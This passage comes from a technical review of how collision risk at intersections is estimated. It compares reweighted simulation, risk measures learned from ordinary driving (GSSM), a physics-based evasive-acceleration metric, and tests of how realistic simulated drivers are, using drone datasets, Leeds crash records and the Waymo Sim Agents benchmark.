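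Supporters can accept all of this and still defend the principle, since the fault lies in not using crash records. Lu and colleagues list realistic accident data among their next steps, and CrashSim shows that a modest number of real cases can improve the simulated seconds before a crash. Records can also correct a simulator without replacing it. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024), for example, fits distributions to recordings of the last five seconds before real rear-end crashes, runs simulations, keeps those that crash about five seconds after the start, and weights them to match the real crash population in severity.

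The weight for each crash type is its share of real crashes divided by its share of simulated ones. If left turns make up 10% of simulated crashes and 20% of real ones, each simulated left-turn crash counts double. If lane changes make up 40% of simulated crashes and 20% of real ones, each counts half. With the remaining half of the simulated crashes weighted up to 60%, a thousand weighted crashes give about the same precision as 820 unweighted ones, so the loss is small. But weights can only rebalance what the simulator produces. If no simulated driver ever freezes at the wheel, weighting cannot add that behavior, and matching the share of left turns does not make the simulated left turns more realistic.

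Real records are also hard to turn into simulations. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild crashes from 100 reports in the CARLA simulator, with road layouts converted from OpenStreetMap. Only 52 succeeded. The most common obstacles were hills or bridges that the software could not represent (17 reports), missing information (10) and contradictory locations (8). Of the 52, 16 happened at intersections. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) enlarges its sample by combining two crash data sets and adding selected near-crashes from SHRP 2, but warns that users must first make sure the added events are suitable substitutes.

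Starting from real crashes does not guarantee realistic frequencies either. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) uses a language model to propose new scenarios from historical crash records. The model's instructions exclude head-on collisions and crashes in which another vehicle hits the test vehicle from behind, and they give an oncoming car turning left across the test vehicle's path as an example of what to avoid. That may be reasonable for a test programme, but a risk model trained on these scenarios would have no examples of this left-turn accident, which INTERSAFE put near the top of its list.

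The most convincing defence would be to fit a simulator to ordinary traffic and some crash records, then show that it predicts the number and types of crashes in records not used to build it. Li and colleagues propose an index for this kind of test, and de Gelder and colleagues want to compare PRISMA's probabilities with real outcomes, but neither team has yet made the comparison. The test would be easiest for the crashes in the two rear-end studies, because both cars travel in one lane and a few speeds and distances describe the scene. A left turn adds a second path and a driver's decision to go, and there are far fewer detailed records for fitting these.

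## The case for learning risk from real driving alone

Crash records for left turns are sparse, and simulated drivers are only as realistic as the assumptions behind them. A third group of researchers avoids both problems by training on ordinary driving, without real or simulated collisions. Drivers complete almost all trips without crashing, and these trips show how much room people normally leave each other. A model can learn this usual spacing and rate a scene as risky when two road users are much closer than that. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, Jiao (2026) argues that encounters without a collision contain more information about collision risk than encounters with one.

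Real driving provides many examples of how drivers normally keep their distance, even when the recordings include no crashes. The motorway recordings behind PRISMA are far too short for a crash to be likely, but they contain hundreds of thousands of situations. Each one shows the distance a driver accepted at a certain speed, so it can help train a model of normal spacing. The same approach works for left turns, because a camera above a busy junction records many of them every day.

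With real recordings, the engineer also does not have to specify p(y|x). For example, there is no need to decide how often an oncoming driver brakes, because the recorded drivers already react to each other and allow for rain, darkness and other people's habits. When they expect trouble, they keep a greater distance, and the model learns that distance.

The argument must also connect unusual scenes to dangerous ones. Jiao does this by describing collisions as the end of a chain of increasingly severe conflicts that lasts for seconds or even minutes. If so, a scene leading to a collision would pass through states that are rare in everyday traffic, and a model could recognise them without having seen an impact. The evidence for this view depends mainly on how well the connection between unusual and dangerous scenes holds.

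### How GSSM turns spacing into a score

The leading example is the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), which Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*. GSSM compares the spacing s between two road users with the usual spacing in the same context X. In the basic version, the context consists of the vehicles' sizes and speeds, the other vehicle's heading, and the direction in which it lies relative to the closing movement. This direction is essential at a junction because a gap of 1.5 metres is normal between cars in neighbouring lanes but alarming when the other car is straight ahead.

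A neural network takes the context and returns two numbers, μ and σ, which define a lognormal distribution of spacing. This means that the logarithm of the spacing follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so spacing is always positive and large values are more spread out than small ones. Training adjusts the network until the recorded spacings are as probable as possible. For a lognormal distribution, that amounts to minimising the average over all recordings of

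$$\ln s + \ln\sigma(X) + \frac{(\ln s-\mu(X))^2}{2\,\sigma(X)^2}$$

The formula contains no collision label. Once trained, the network gives the share of normal encounters in the same context that are closer than the present one:

$$F(s|X) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln s - \mu(X)}{\sigma(X)}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

GSSM then borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest value in a sample. Take n normal encounters in the same context. The probability that all of them have a larger spacing than the present one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this probability to one half and solving for n gives

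$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-F(s|X))}$$

The result is a risk level, where 50 means that the current spacing is about as small as the smallest spacing in 50 normal encounters.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network has learned a median spacing of 12 metres and a σ of 0.5 for a given moment in a particular kind of left turn. At a spacing of 12 metres, F is one half and n is 1. At 4 metres, the logarithm is 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, F is 1.4% and n is 49. At 3 metres, F is 0.28% and n is about 250, so one metre less makes the scene about five times as extreme. If the median were 20 metres, a spacing of 4 metres would give an n of about 1,100.

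Because n depends only on F and rises as F falls, the extreme-value step does not change how scenes rank by danger. It stretches the scale at the dangerous end, where values of F are close to zero and hard to compare. The ranking comes entirely from the learned lognormal distributions, including their lower tails, for which even large recordings contain few examples.

### The test on crashes and near-crashes

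Jiao and colleagues trained GSSM on several driving datasets without using crashes or risk labels, then tested it on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes from SHRP 2. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect measure. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, recall is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm, and the curve plots one against the other as the alarm threshold changes. The basic version of GSSM scored 0.900, against 0.824 and 0.818 for two established measures.

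The median warning came 2.6 seconds ahead. In that time, the oncoming car in the left-turn example, travelling at 12 metres per second, covers 31 metres. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops within about 22 metres, so a typical warning would leave enough room to stop.

Jiao reports that data on weather, lighting and road surface all improved GSSM's results, and that rain and wet roads are associated with higher risk. GSSM learns from these conditions in the combinations that occur in real driving, which is an advantage over the simulators that Li and colleagues criticised for drawing conditions independently at random.

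More training data generally helped too, but when Jiao and colleagues added driving recorded at intersections, accuracy on crossing events first rose and then fell. A possible reason is that what the model treats as normal depends on where the recordings come from. If drivers at the added intersections routinely pass close to each other, the network learns to treat close passes as normal, even at intersections where they are a sign of trouble. This is a concern for intersection risk models, because the main argument for learning from real driving alone is that abundant data will make up for the lack of crashes.

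### Which crashes remained in the test

Jiao and colleagues started with 1,942 recorded crashes and kept 110, fewer than 6%. (The SHRP 2 database description lists only 1,549 crashes.) Some of this loss is harmless, because a measure of the spacing between vehicles can't be expected to predict a tyre hitting a kerb.

The instrumented cars also had radar only at the front, so the data leave out important crashes. Researchers need the paths of both cars to compute the spacing between them, and a car approaching from the side may enter the radar's field of view late or not at all. Most of the junction situations that Simon and colleagues identified involve a car approaching from the side. The remaining crashes are those in which the other vehicle was visible ahead for some time, which are also the easiest to predict from spacing.

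Crossing and turning events made up 13.6% of the 4,875 reconstructed events in the larger test set, or about 660. In the US figures in Jiao's dissertation, 61% of crashes between road users in 2021 to 2023 happened at intersections, and 57% of those were angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits another from the side or at a slant. Intersection angle crashes were therefore about 35% of the total. If the same 13.6% share held among the 110 crashes, only about fifteen would involve crossing or turning. The test therefore gives much stronger evidence about following and merging than about left turns against oncoming traffic.

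Near-crashes make up 96% of the 2,591 events, and as in CrashSim's library, the problem is that somebody noticed the danger in each of them. The test therefore mostly measures how well GSSM predicts that a driver will soon brake hard or swerve, and crashes in which nobody reacts have little effect on the result.

A radar often tracks several objects at once, so to score a warning, the researchers had to identify the conflicting object. They chose it by a vote among the methods under test. This works well when the methods agree, and it prevents any one method from determining the choice. But a vehicle that most of the methods miss cannot be selected, so the test may leave out some of their shared failures. The vote probably inflates the scores of all the methods more than it favours GSSM over the others.

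On intersections, Jiao and colleagues reply that GSSM was more accurate and timelier than the existing measures in each kind of interaction they examined, including turning. That supports the ranking of the methods but does little to establish how many real intersection crashes GSSM would catch, since the crashes missing from the data are missing for every method.

### Unusual and dangerous scenes

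GSSM assumes that, in a given context, a smaller spacing always means more risk. This is usually right for two cars that keep their speed and direction, but drivers also decide what to do based on the spacing. Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left and an oncoming car is travelling at 12 metres per second. When that car is 15 metres away, practically every driver waits. When it is 40 metres away, some drivers turn, although the car will arrive in 3.3 seconds and a slow turn takes 3.5, so the collision risk may be higher at 40 metres than at 15. GSSM would rate the closer car as riskier unless the context shows that the turning driver has decided to wait, and in the basic version the context includes only the state of the vehicles at one moment.

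Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, object to the broader inference that rare situations are dangerous. An arrangement of vehicles can be rare but safe, or common but hazardous, as when drivers follow too closely on a busy motorway. If most drivers do this, the spacing is normal and n stays near 1, even though a sudden stop ahead would cause a pile-up.

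GSSM partly addresses both halves of the objection. It treats spacing as risky only when it is smaller than usual, so an unusually large gap never raises an alarm. It also compares each spacing with others in the same context, and a more detailed context leaves fewer harmless cases that look unusual. It is less able to detect common but dangerous habits, because it learns what is normal from driving that includes them.

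Li, Zhong and colleagues also provide an outside test of GSSM, which they ran to compare it with their own method. Their method learns from pairs of moments which one is more dangerous. They used 180 conflict sequences and 129 safe ones from the 100-car study, along with crashes from SHRP 2, and included three formulas for comparison. TTC2D extends time-to-collision to movement in two dimensions, time advantage estimates how far apart in time two road users will pass a common point, and the emergency index measures how much evasive action a situation demands.

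The table gives the false-alarm rate on safe sequences, averaged over the thresholds at which a measure catches at least 90% of dangerous sequences. The warning time is the longest average warning each measure gives while at least 90% of its alarms are justified.

| Measure | False alarms, 100-car study | False alarms, SHRP 2 crashes | Warning time, 100-car study | Warning time, SHRP 2 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
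| TTC2D | 19.9% | 48.0% | 3.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage | 16.0% | 55.8% | 2.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index | 16.1% | 55.0% | 3.5 s | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 17.2% | 23.5% | 3.5 s | 2.6 s |

In the 100-car study, GSSM did no better than the formulas. On the SHRP 2 crashes it was clearly better, with less than half the formulas' false alarms, and its warning time matched the 2.6 seconds that Jiao and colleagues reported. The advantage of learned spacing therefore depends on the data, and the matching warning times both come from SHRP 2.

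The false-alarm rates are still high. On SHRP 2, GSSM raised an alarm in nearly a quarter of the safe sequences. In the 100-car study, the safe sequences also excluded braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared, which removes many of the ordinary moments most likely to cause a false alarm, so a driver in city traffic might see more false alarms.

### A ranking is not a probability

The quantified risk is a score for ranking situations, and Jiao says in the introduction to her dissertation that it is not an absolute probability of a collision. Two situations with the same score can have different chances of ending in a crash because drivers and vehicles differ. An n of 250 therefore means that a spacing is very unusual, not that one in 250 such encounters ends in a collision.

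Using GSSM's scores only to rank situations answers the objection that they are uncalibrated, but limits their use. A ranking is enough to choose which recordings to inspect or to compare two manoeuvres. An automated car that has to weigh the harm of a crash against the drawbacks of waiting needs the crash probability, P(C|x), and so does a warning system that uses Motro and colleagues' threshold of 1% or 9%.

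To convert scores into probabilities, an engineer would have to count how many encounters at each risk level end in a crash. Divided among ten levels, the 110 crashes come to eleven per level, which gives an error of about 30% by the square-root rule described above. The engineer would also have to count all encounters at each level, using ordinary driving recorded with the same equipment. Learning from real driving alone therefore still requires crash data, but only for calibration. Calibration needs fewer crashes than training a network on them would, since ten probabilities are easier to estimate than thousands of weights.

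### A physical formula without training

If one objection to GSSM is that normal behaviour makes a poor standard, physics is an alternative. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, measure how hard it would be to avoid a collision. Their measure, evasive acceleration (EA), has no parameters learned from data. It is the smallest constant acceleration that, applied to the relative movement of two road users, keeps them from touching:

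$$EA = \min_{a}\|a\| \quad\text{such that}\quad r^0(\tau)+\tfrac12 a(\tau-t)^2 \notin \mathcal{C}\ \text{ for all } \tau \text{ in } [t,\,t+T]$$

Here r⁰(τ) is the position of one road user relative to the other at a future time τ if neither reacts, T is how far ahead the calculation extends, and 𝒞 is the set of relative positions in which their outlines overlap. Braking, speeding up or swerving by either road user counts as a reaction.

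Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 12 metres per second from 30 metres away. The time-to-collision is 2.5 seconds, and avoiding the crash by braking alone would take a deceleration of 12² / (2 × 30) = 2.4 metres per second squared. If the cars overlap by their full width of 1.8 metres, steering clear in 2.5 seconds takes a sideways acceleration of 2 × 1.8 / 2.5² = 0.58 metres per second squared. If they overlap by 20 centimetres, it takes 0.06. The time-to-collision is the same in both cases, but EA, here the sideways acceleration, differs by a factor of nine.

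A straight-line forecast would be misleading at an intersection because a turning car's path curves. Cheng and colleagues therefore compute EA four times, with each car either going straight or continuing to turn at its current rate, and average the results. This takes about 5 milliseconds.

Two of the examples come from intersections. In the first, two cars merge safely after one yields. EA rises to 1.21 metres per second squared and begins to fall once the yielding car brakes at 1.42. TTC2D reaches its lowest value, 1.64 seconds, when the conflict is almost over and EA is down to 0.07. The second is a side-on crash between two cars in Hunan, China. EA is 1.25 at 1.7 seconds before impact and 32 at 0.1 seconds, far more than two cars could achieve together. The 1.25 is close to the peak of 1.21 in the first conflict. The outcomes differed because of what the drivers did next, which EA does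 not include.

Cheng and colleagues tested EA on 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 ordinary conflicts from Germany, China and the United States. They set each measure's alarm threshold so that a fixed share of ordinary conflicts would trigger it, and counted a warning only if it stayed on until just before impact. The table shows the median warning times.

| Ordinary conflicts that trigger an alarm | EA | TTC2D | TTC |
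|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 s | 1.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 5% | 1.6 s | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 1% | 1.2 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| 0.5% | 1.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

In the urban recordings, the loosest threshold would produce an alarm about every 4 minutes and the strictest about every 77 minutes. Drivers might tolerate the strictest setting, but its median warning time of 1.1 seconds is barely longer than the average reaction time of 0.92 seconds that de Gelder and colleagues used. An automated car reacts faster and could make better use of the warning.

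The test also shows that the outcome of an encounter becomes predictable only late. Cheng and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether a conflict will end in a crash each measure removes. EA removes 11% of it at three seconds before impact, 33% at two seconds and 76% at one second. Averaged over the last three seconds, it removes 53.5%, which is 31% more than the 40.8% removed by the best of the other measures. The paper's headline figure for the smallest improvement is 54% because it averages the relative gains at each moment, which are largest early on, when every measure removes little uncertainty.

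Some features of the test favour EA. Ordinary conflicts were included only if their time-to-collision was 5 seconds or less by at least one of three versions of that measure, so the harmless cases already look risky by such measures. The crashes also come from a different database than the ordinary conflicts, and differences in how researchers reconstructed the movements could affect the scores. Neither feature seems likely to explain why EA gives twice the warning time of TTC2D at the strict thresholds.

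Cheng and colleagues' comparison does not include GSSM. EA's precision-recall area of 0.901, for the period from 1.5 to 0.1 seconds before impact, is nearly equal to GSSM's 0.900, but these figures cannot be used to rank the two measures. They come from different events with different shares of dangerous cases, and the area depends on that share. EA's test uses up to fifteen moments from each crash and one from each ordinary conflict, so about 18% of its cases are dangerous and random guessing would score about 0.18.

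Cheng and colleagues list other limits of EA. It gives acceleration the same weight in every direction, although a turning driver cannot always swerve into the next lane or over a kerb. It handles only two road users at a time and does not account for how severe a collision would be. GSSM's limits are partly the reverse. The recorded spacing it learns from reflects kerbs, lanes and the customs of a junction without anyone having to specify them. But learning from that spacing can lead the model to rate a common dangerous habit as safe, which a formula does not do.

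*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches by letting learned context adjust a physical formula within fixed bounds. Its measure, FutureRisk, agreed better with recorded collision labels than existing measures did, and it worked on a second data set without retraining. Both data sets, DeepAccident and Bench2Drive, come from the CARLA simulator, so the evidence for this compromise comes from simulated collisions.

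## Whether simulated vehicles move and react like real ones

A risk model trained on simulated collisions learns how the simulated drivers behave. Comparing the simulation with recordings of real junctions shows how closely those drivers match real ones. Drone recordings are the most useful because they show the whole junction from above, including both road users in every encounter.

The inD data set covers four junctions without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. *The inD Dataset* (2019) announced more than 11,500 road users, and *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) now gives 13,599 in about 10 hours of video, with positions accurate to about 10 centimetres. INTERACTION has drone recordings from the United States, Germany and China. SinD covers a junction with traffic lights in Tianjin, and Li,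 Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SinD 2.0*, extend it to six such junctions in four Chinese cities, with about 53,000 road users in 22.8 hours. They measured the same features at every site:

| Junction | Spread of turning paths around the lane centre (standard deviation) | Median accepted gap | Interactions with three or more road users | Interactions of 5 s or longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changchun | 6.4 m | 3.6 s | 44% | 19% |
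| Tianjin | 2.1 m | 5.1 s | 34% | 27% |
| Xi'an | 3.6 m | 4.6 s | 39% | 28% |
| Chongqing, skewed | 2.0 m | 6.4 s | 54% | 39% |
| Chongqing, narrow | 4.7 m | 5.0 s | 35% | 31% |
| Chongqing, roundabout-like | 1.9 m | 7.6 s | 42% | 33% |

The accepted gap is the time an opposing vehicle still needs to reach the conflict point when the turning vehicle passes through it. An interaction links road users who are within 15 metres of each other and whose predicted paths may conflict in the next five seconds.

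### Paths and speeds through the turn

A checkpoint generator produces turning paths that vary far too little. With the triangular error of ±0.6 metres used in the worked left turn, a checkpoint has a standard deviation of 0.24 metres, which the Bézier curve averages down to about 0.15 metres in the middle of the junction. Even the junction with the least spread in the table has more than ten times that amount. Some of the difference may be systematic, because drivers' usual path need not follow the mapped lane centre. Li, Fu and colleagues found that drivers making the same left turn in Changchun followed several distinct tracks, whereas a triangular distribution has only one peak.

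A wider triangle would not solve the problem, because it would also push cars out of their lanes on the approach. Real drivers have lane markings to follow on the approach but few inside the junction, so their paths should vary most in the middle, where the generator's paths vary least.

Li, Fu and colleagues plotted every recorded moment by speed and acceleration and outlined the region that holds 95% of the points. The region for Changchun is 2.4 times as large as the one for Tianjin. If a generator gives each car a constant speed, acceleration is always zero and the region shrinks to a line. Drawing a separate speed at each checkpoint adds acceleration, but if every checkpoint uses the same distribution, half of the cars will speed up towards the middle of the turn, where most real drivers slow down.

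Drawing speed and path independently also breaks the link between them. *A Simulation Framework for Synthetic Data Generation and Safety Assessment at Intersections* (Dimauro, Cafiso and colleagues, 2026) covers two T-junctions in Sicily, where left-turn radii range from 5 to 15 metres at one and from 9 to 14 metres at the other. At 7 metres per second, a turn with a 15-metre radius needs a sideways acceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared. A 5-metre radius needs 9.8, about the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. A generator that draws speed and path separately is as likely to assign 7 metres per second to the tight turn as to the wide one. The drone figures for speed and path width describe whole junctions rather than single turns, so they do not show how strong the link is. However, the three junctions with the widest range of speeds and accelerations also have the widest spread of paths.

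### Which gaps drivers accept

Time-shifting does not account for drivers choosing when to turn. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) quotes an old rule of thumb that drivers on a side road need a gap of about 6 seconds to cross and 4 seconds to merge. *Deep Learning-Based Risk Classification for Gap Acceptance Decisions at Unsignalized Intersections* (Jahan, 2026) cites a study of 64 T-junctions that found critical gaps of 5.25 to 6.19 seconds.

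In the worked left-turn example, the oncoming car was 1.86 seconds away when the host reached the conflict point. That is about half the median gap that drivers accept in Changchun, where accepted gaps are shortest, and starting the oncoming car earlier shortens the gap further. Collisions in this example happen only when the gap is less than 1.2 seconds.

How often real drivers accept gaps shorter than 1.2 seconds depends on the tail of the distribution, which the median does not determine. If accepted gaps in Tianjin follow a lognormal distribution with the measured median of 5.1 seconds, drivers accept such gaps in about 0.016% of turns when the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4, and in 0.2%, twelve times as often, when it is 0.5. Spreading time shifts evenly over ten seconds puts 12% of encounters in that range, at least 60 times the share under either assumption.

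At an all-way stop in the INTERACTION dataset, Jahan found a post-encroachment time (PET) of 1 second or less in 858 of 978 crossings. This share is high mainly because the calculation used a 612-square-metre box covering most of the junction as the shared patch, and counted PET as zero whenever both cars were inside it, even at opposite ends.

Jahan's study also suggests that one set of gap parameters will not fit every junction. Networks trained to recognise the low-PET crossings at the all-way stop scored about 0.97 on held-out crossings there, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of them scored 0.65 at a T-junction, though that figure is imprecise because it is based on only 45 crossings.

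### What one driver's braking changes

The effect of reactions can be calculated for the worked left turn, in which the host turns at 5 metres per second and the oncoming car approaches at 12 metres per second. If the oncoming car starts 1.0 second earlier than in the original scene, the cars touch after 2.58 seconds.

If the oncoming driver notices the turn and starts braking at 1.0 second, at a mild 3 metres per second squared, the cars do not collide. When the host clears the lane at 2.91 seconds, the oncoming car has travelled 17.4 metres since it began to brake, instead of the 22.9 it would have covered without braking, and is still 1.5 metres short of the place where the cars would have met.

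If the oncoming car starts 2.5 seconds earlier, it is too close for its driver to prevent the collision, even by braking at 7 metres per second squared. The turning driver can still prevent it by braking at 3 metres per second squared from the start of the scene, which stops the turning car after 4.2 metres, about 40 centimetres short of the oncoming car's track. Braking this way prevents every collision in the example, whatever the time shift.

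Suppose each driver fails to react in 1 of 100 such encounters, independently of the other. With a shift of 1.0 second, either driver can prevent the collision, so the risk is 1 in 10,000. With a shift of 2.5 seconds, only the turning driver can, so the risk is 1 in 100. The generator labels both scenes as certain collisions, overstating the risk by a factor of 10,000 in the first and 100 in the second. A network trained on these labels learns that the two scenes are equally dangerous.

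Replaying recorded trajectories has the same flaw. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) warn that replayed road users greatly overstate how aggressive people are, because they never deviate from their routes. The researchers consider rule-based drivers, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, too accommodating. That model sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead.

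Real encounters often last longer than the few seconds a generator simulates. At the skewed Chongqing junction, one interaction in ten lasts more than 21 seconds, as road users repeatedly adjust to each other. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) treats the left turn as a game between two drivers who respond imperfectly to each other. Data for such models are limited. The study's 132 minutes of drone video from two Florida junctions yielded 819 usable frames, which is under half a minute of interaction if the frames are consecutive.

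Engineers can also add reactions to sampled trajectories, as Dimauro and colleagues did for a car turning left across the path of a cyclist. Each run draws a speed, a reaction time and a braking strength for both road users. They move independently until they can see each other, and after the reaction time each may brake, depending on how close in time the other is. Average braking strengths range from 2.5 to 8.5 metres per second squared for cars and from 1.5 to 5.5 for bicycles. The researchers compared 1,000 simulated speed profiles with recordings and found a good match, but only for road users crossing alone, with nobody to react to. The reactions are based on published distributions.

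### Traffic lights, pedestrians and a third road user

A traffic light determines which cars can meet. *SIND* (2022) describes a two-phase signal in Tianjin, where left-turning cars share the green light with oncoming traffic and must give way to it. Where left turns have their own phase, the same two cars can collide only if one runs a red light. Shifting a car's trajectory in time without regard to the signal mixes these two situations.

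How often drivers run red lights also varies by site, whereas in a checkpoint generator the engineer chooses the rate. Li, Fu and colleagues report rates of 18% for motor vehicles at the roundabout-like junction in Chongqing and 14% at the skewed one. In Tianjin, the rate was 42% for cyclists and other non-motorised road users. Fixed rules identified the violations from trajectories and signal times, without a full manual check, so the exact rates are uncertain.

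The 2007 generator simulates only two cars, although pedestrians and two-wheeler riders make up about 43% of road users in inD, 63% in SinD and 35% in SinD 2.0. Checkpoints along a lane would describe many of their movements poorly. Pedestrians in Tianjin walked 58% of their distance outside the marked crossings. In Xi'an, 266 of 1,447 pedestrians and riders lingered in the middle of the junction for at least 3 seconds, in the way of turning cars.

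At the six sites, between 34% and 54% of interactions involved at least three road users at any given moment. A generator that simulates only two cars never produces the collisions that a third road user can cause between the other two, for example when a turning driver stops for a pedestrian in the exit lane and blocks oncoming traffic.

### Distraction and late reactions

Drone video does not show where drivers are looking, so these data sets contain no measured rate of distraction. Generators that simulate driver reactions take their reaction times from other studies. In the distribution PRISMA uses, the average is 0.92 seconds and only one driver in 50,000 takes longer than 3 seconds.

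If 1% of drivers are distracted and react after 2.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, the overall average rises by less than 0.02 seconds, which hardly any recording of ordinary traffic would reveal. But about one driver in 320 then takes longer than 3 seconds to react, more than 150 times as many as if no one were distracted. Those drivers cause a large share of the collisions, so a generator can match the average reaction time almost exactly and still badly misrepresent the risk.

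### Predicting crashes at five junctions in Leeds

Comparing one feature at a time does not show the combined effect of the errors. To measure that, traffic engineers simulate a whole junction and compare the predicted number of crashes with police records. The Federal Highway Administration's 2008 validation tested conventional simulators this way. Simulated conflicts correlated with real crashes overall, but the simulators produced too few conflicts between left-turning cars and oncoming traffic.

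Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, repeated the test with a driving model learned from data. They simulated one morning rush hour at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England, running each junction five times. One set of simulations used the Wiedemann model, which is standard and rule-based. The other used Control-ITRA, a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Both sets matched the measured traffic volumes.

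The learned drivers matched recorded traffic more closely than the rule-based ones. Liu and colleagues compared the simulated and recorded distributions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For time-to-collision (TTC), the divergence was 0.025 for the learned drivers and 0.106 for the rule-based ones. For speed, it was 0.096 and 0.292, respectively. The rule-based cars also followed nearly identical paths. One flaw in the learned drivers was that they never went faster than 10 metres per second.

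To get from conflicts to crashes, Liu and colleagues treated a crash as a conflict in which TTC falls to zero. They fitted a curve to the lowest TTC values and extended it to zero. With the sign of TTC reversed, a threshold u, a scale σ and a shape ξ, the chance that a conflict beyond the threshold becomes a crash is

$$R = \left(1+\xi\,\frac{0-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The result is sensitive to the shape parameter, ξ. At the junction with the most crashes, the pooled fit had a threshold of 0.8 seconds, a σ of 0.21 and a ξ of −0.15, which gives a chance of about 0.35%. Changing ξ to −0.20 lowers the chance to 0.08%.

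The table compares the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023. The last row is a benchmark calculated here from the same records, assuming one crash a year at every junction.

| Basis of the prediction | Junctions within the 95% interval of the real rate | Average error, crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based drivers, conflicts | 0 of 5 | 0.67 |
| Learned drivers, conflicts, each simulated hour fitted separately | 5 of 5 | 0.61 |
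| Learned drivers, conflicts, all hours pooled | 3 of 5 | 0.56 |
| Learned drivers, simulated crashes | 0 of 5 | 9,811 |
| One crash a year everywhere | 4 of 5 | 0.53 |

The rule-based driver model's predictions were zero at all five junctions, and at four of them the fit was statistically invalid. The error of 0.67 comes from the one valid junction, and counting all five would raise it to 1.13. Earlier studies that predicted crashes successfully had adjusted the model to traffic at each site. Liu and colleagues deliberately used its default settings, because a junction that exists only as a plan has no traffic to adjust to. The Intelligent Driver Model did no better with its default settings.

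The learned drivers' success is less certain than five out of five suggests. The five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide, and the constant guess does about as well. The learned drivers did identify the most dangerous junction, which the constant guess cannot do. They predicted 4.25 or 2.11 crashes a year there, and the real rate was 2.67. The published formula multiplies R by the hours in a year divided by the hours simulated. It leaves out the number of conflicts and treats every hour like the morning rush.

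Simulated crash counts were useless as direct predictions of real crash rates. The published yearly figures correspond to 27 crashes in five simulated hours at one junction, one crash at another and none at the remaining three. Across all five junctions, the simulated crash rate was about 8,700 times the real one. Liu and colleagues had expected this failure because the network's training data contain few or no crashes. This matters most for risk models, since the collision labels in simulated training data come from simulated crashes and not from a curve fitted to near misses.

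### How researchers score realism

The best-known measure of realism for simulated traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving company Waymo started in 2023. A model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and has to simulate up to 128 road users for the next 8 seconds, producing 32 versions of each scene. It has to update every road user ten times a second in response to the others, which rules out trajectories fixed in advance, such as those of a checkpoint generator.

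The score compares simulated and recorded driving on nine quantities. Four describe movement (linear and angular speed and acceleration), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and TTC), and two concern the edge of the road. For each quantity, the organisers build a histogram from the 32 simulated versions and use it to estimate the probability of the recorded value. The final score is a weighted average of these probabilities, in which collisions and leaving the road originally counted double.

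In 2023, cars that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. A copy of the real recording reached only 0.722, because road users' behaviour varies over the 8 seconds and the histograms ignore the timing. Scores have since risen, but *RLFTSim* (2026) notes that old and new scores are not directly comparable, because the organisers changed the weights in 2025 and added a term for traffic-light violations. Under the new weights, the leading models are almost tied. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for RLFTSim, and *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists a third model, SMART-R1, at 0.7855.

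A high realism score does not guarantee a realistic collision rate. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, tested SMART, a model that predicts movement in half-second pieces much as a language model predicts words. It scored 0.763 for realism, but 15.1% of its scenes contained a collision, against 5.2% of the recorded ones. Steering SMART away from unsafe movements lowered the share to 11.9% but also lowered the realism score to about 0.72. They attribute the lower realism score to flaws in the recordings, in which a driver may brake for something the recording car could not see. Similarly, Cornelisse and colleagues found that a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving scored higher than their self-play drivers (0.755 against 0.725) but collided more often.

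### From ordinary driving to the seconds before a crash

The collisions in 5.2% of recorded scenes cannot all be real crashes. In the recordings, 0.56% of road users overlap with another at some point in a scene, or about one collision per road user for every 25 minutes of movement. Cars in the US crash about once every 8,300 hours of driving. Most of the overlaps are presumably errors in the tracked positions or sizes, so the benchmark's collision figure is mostly noise.

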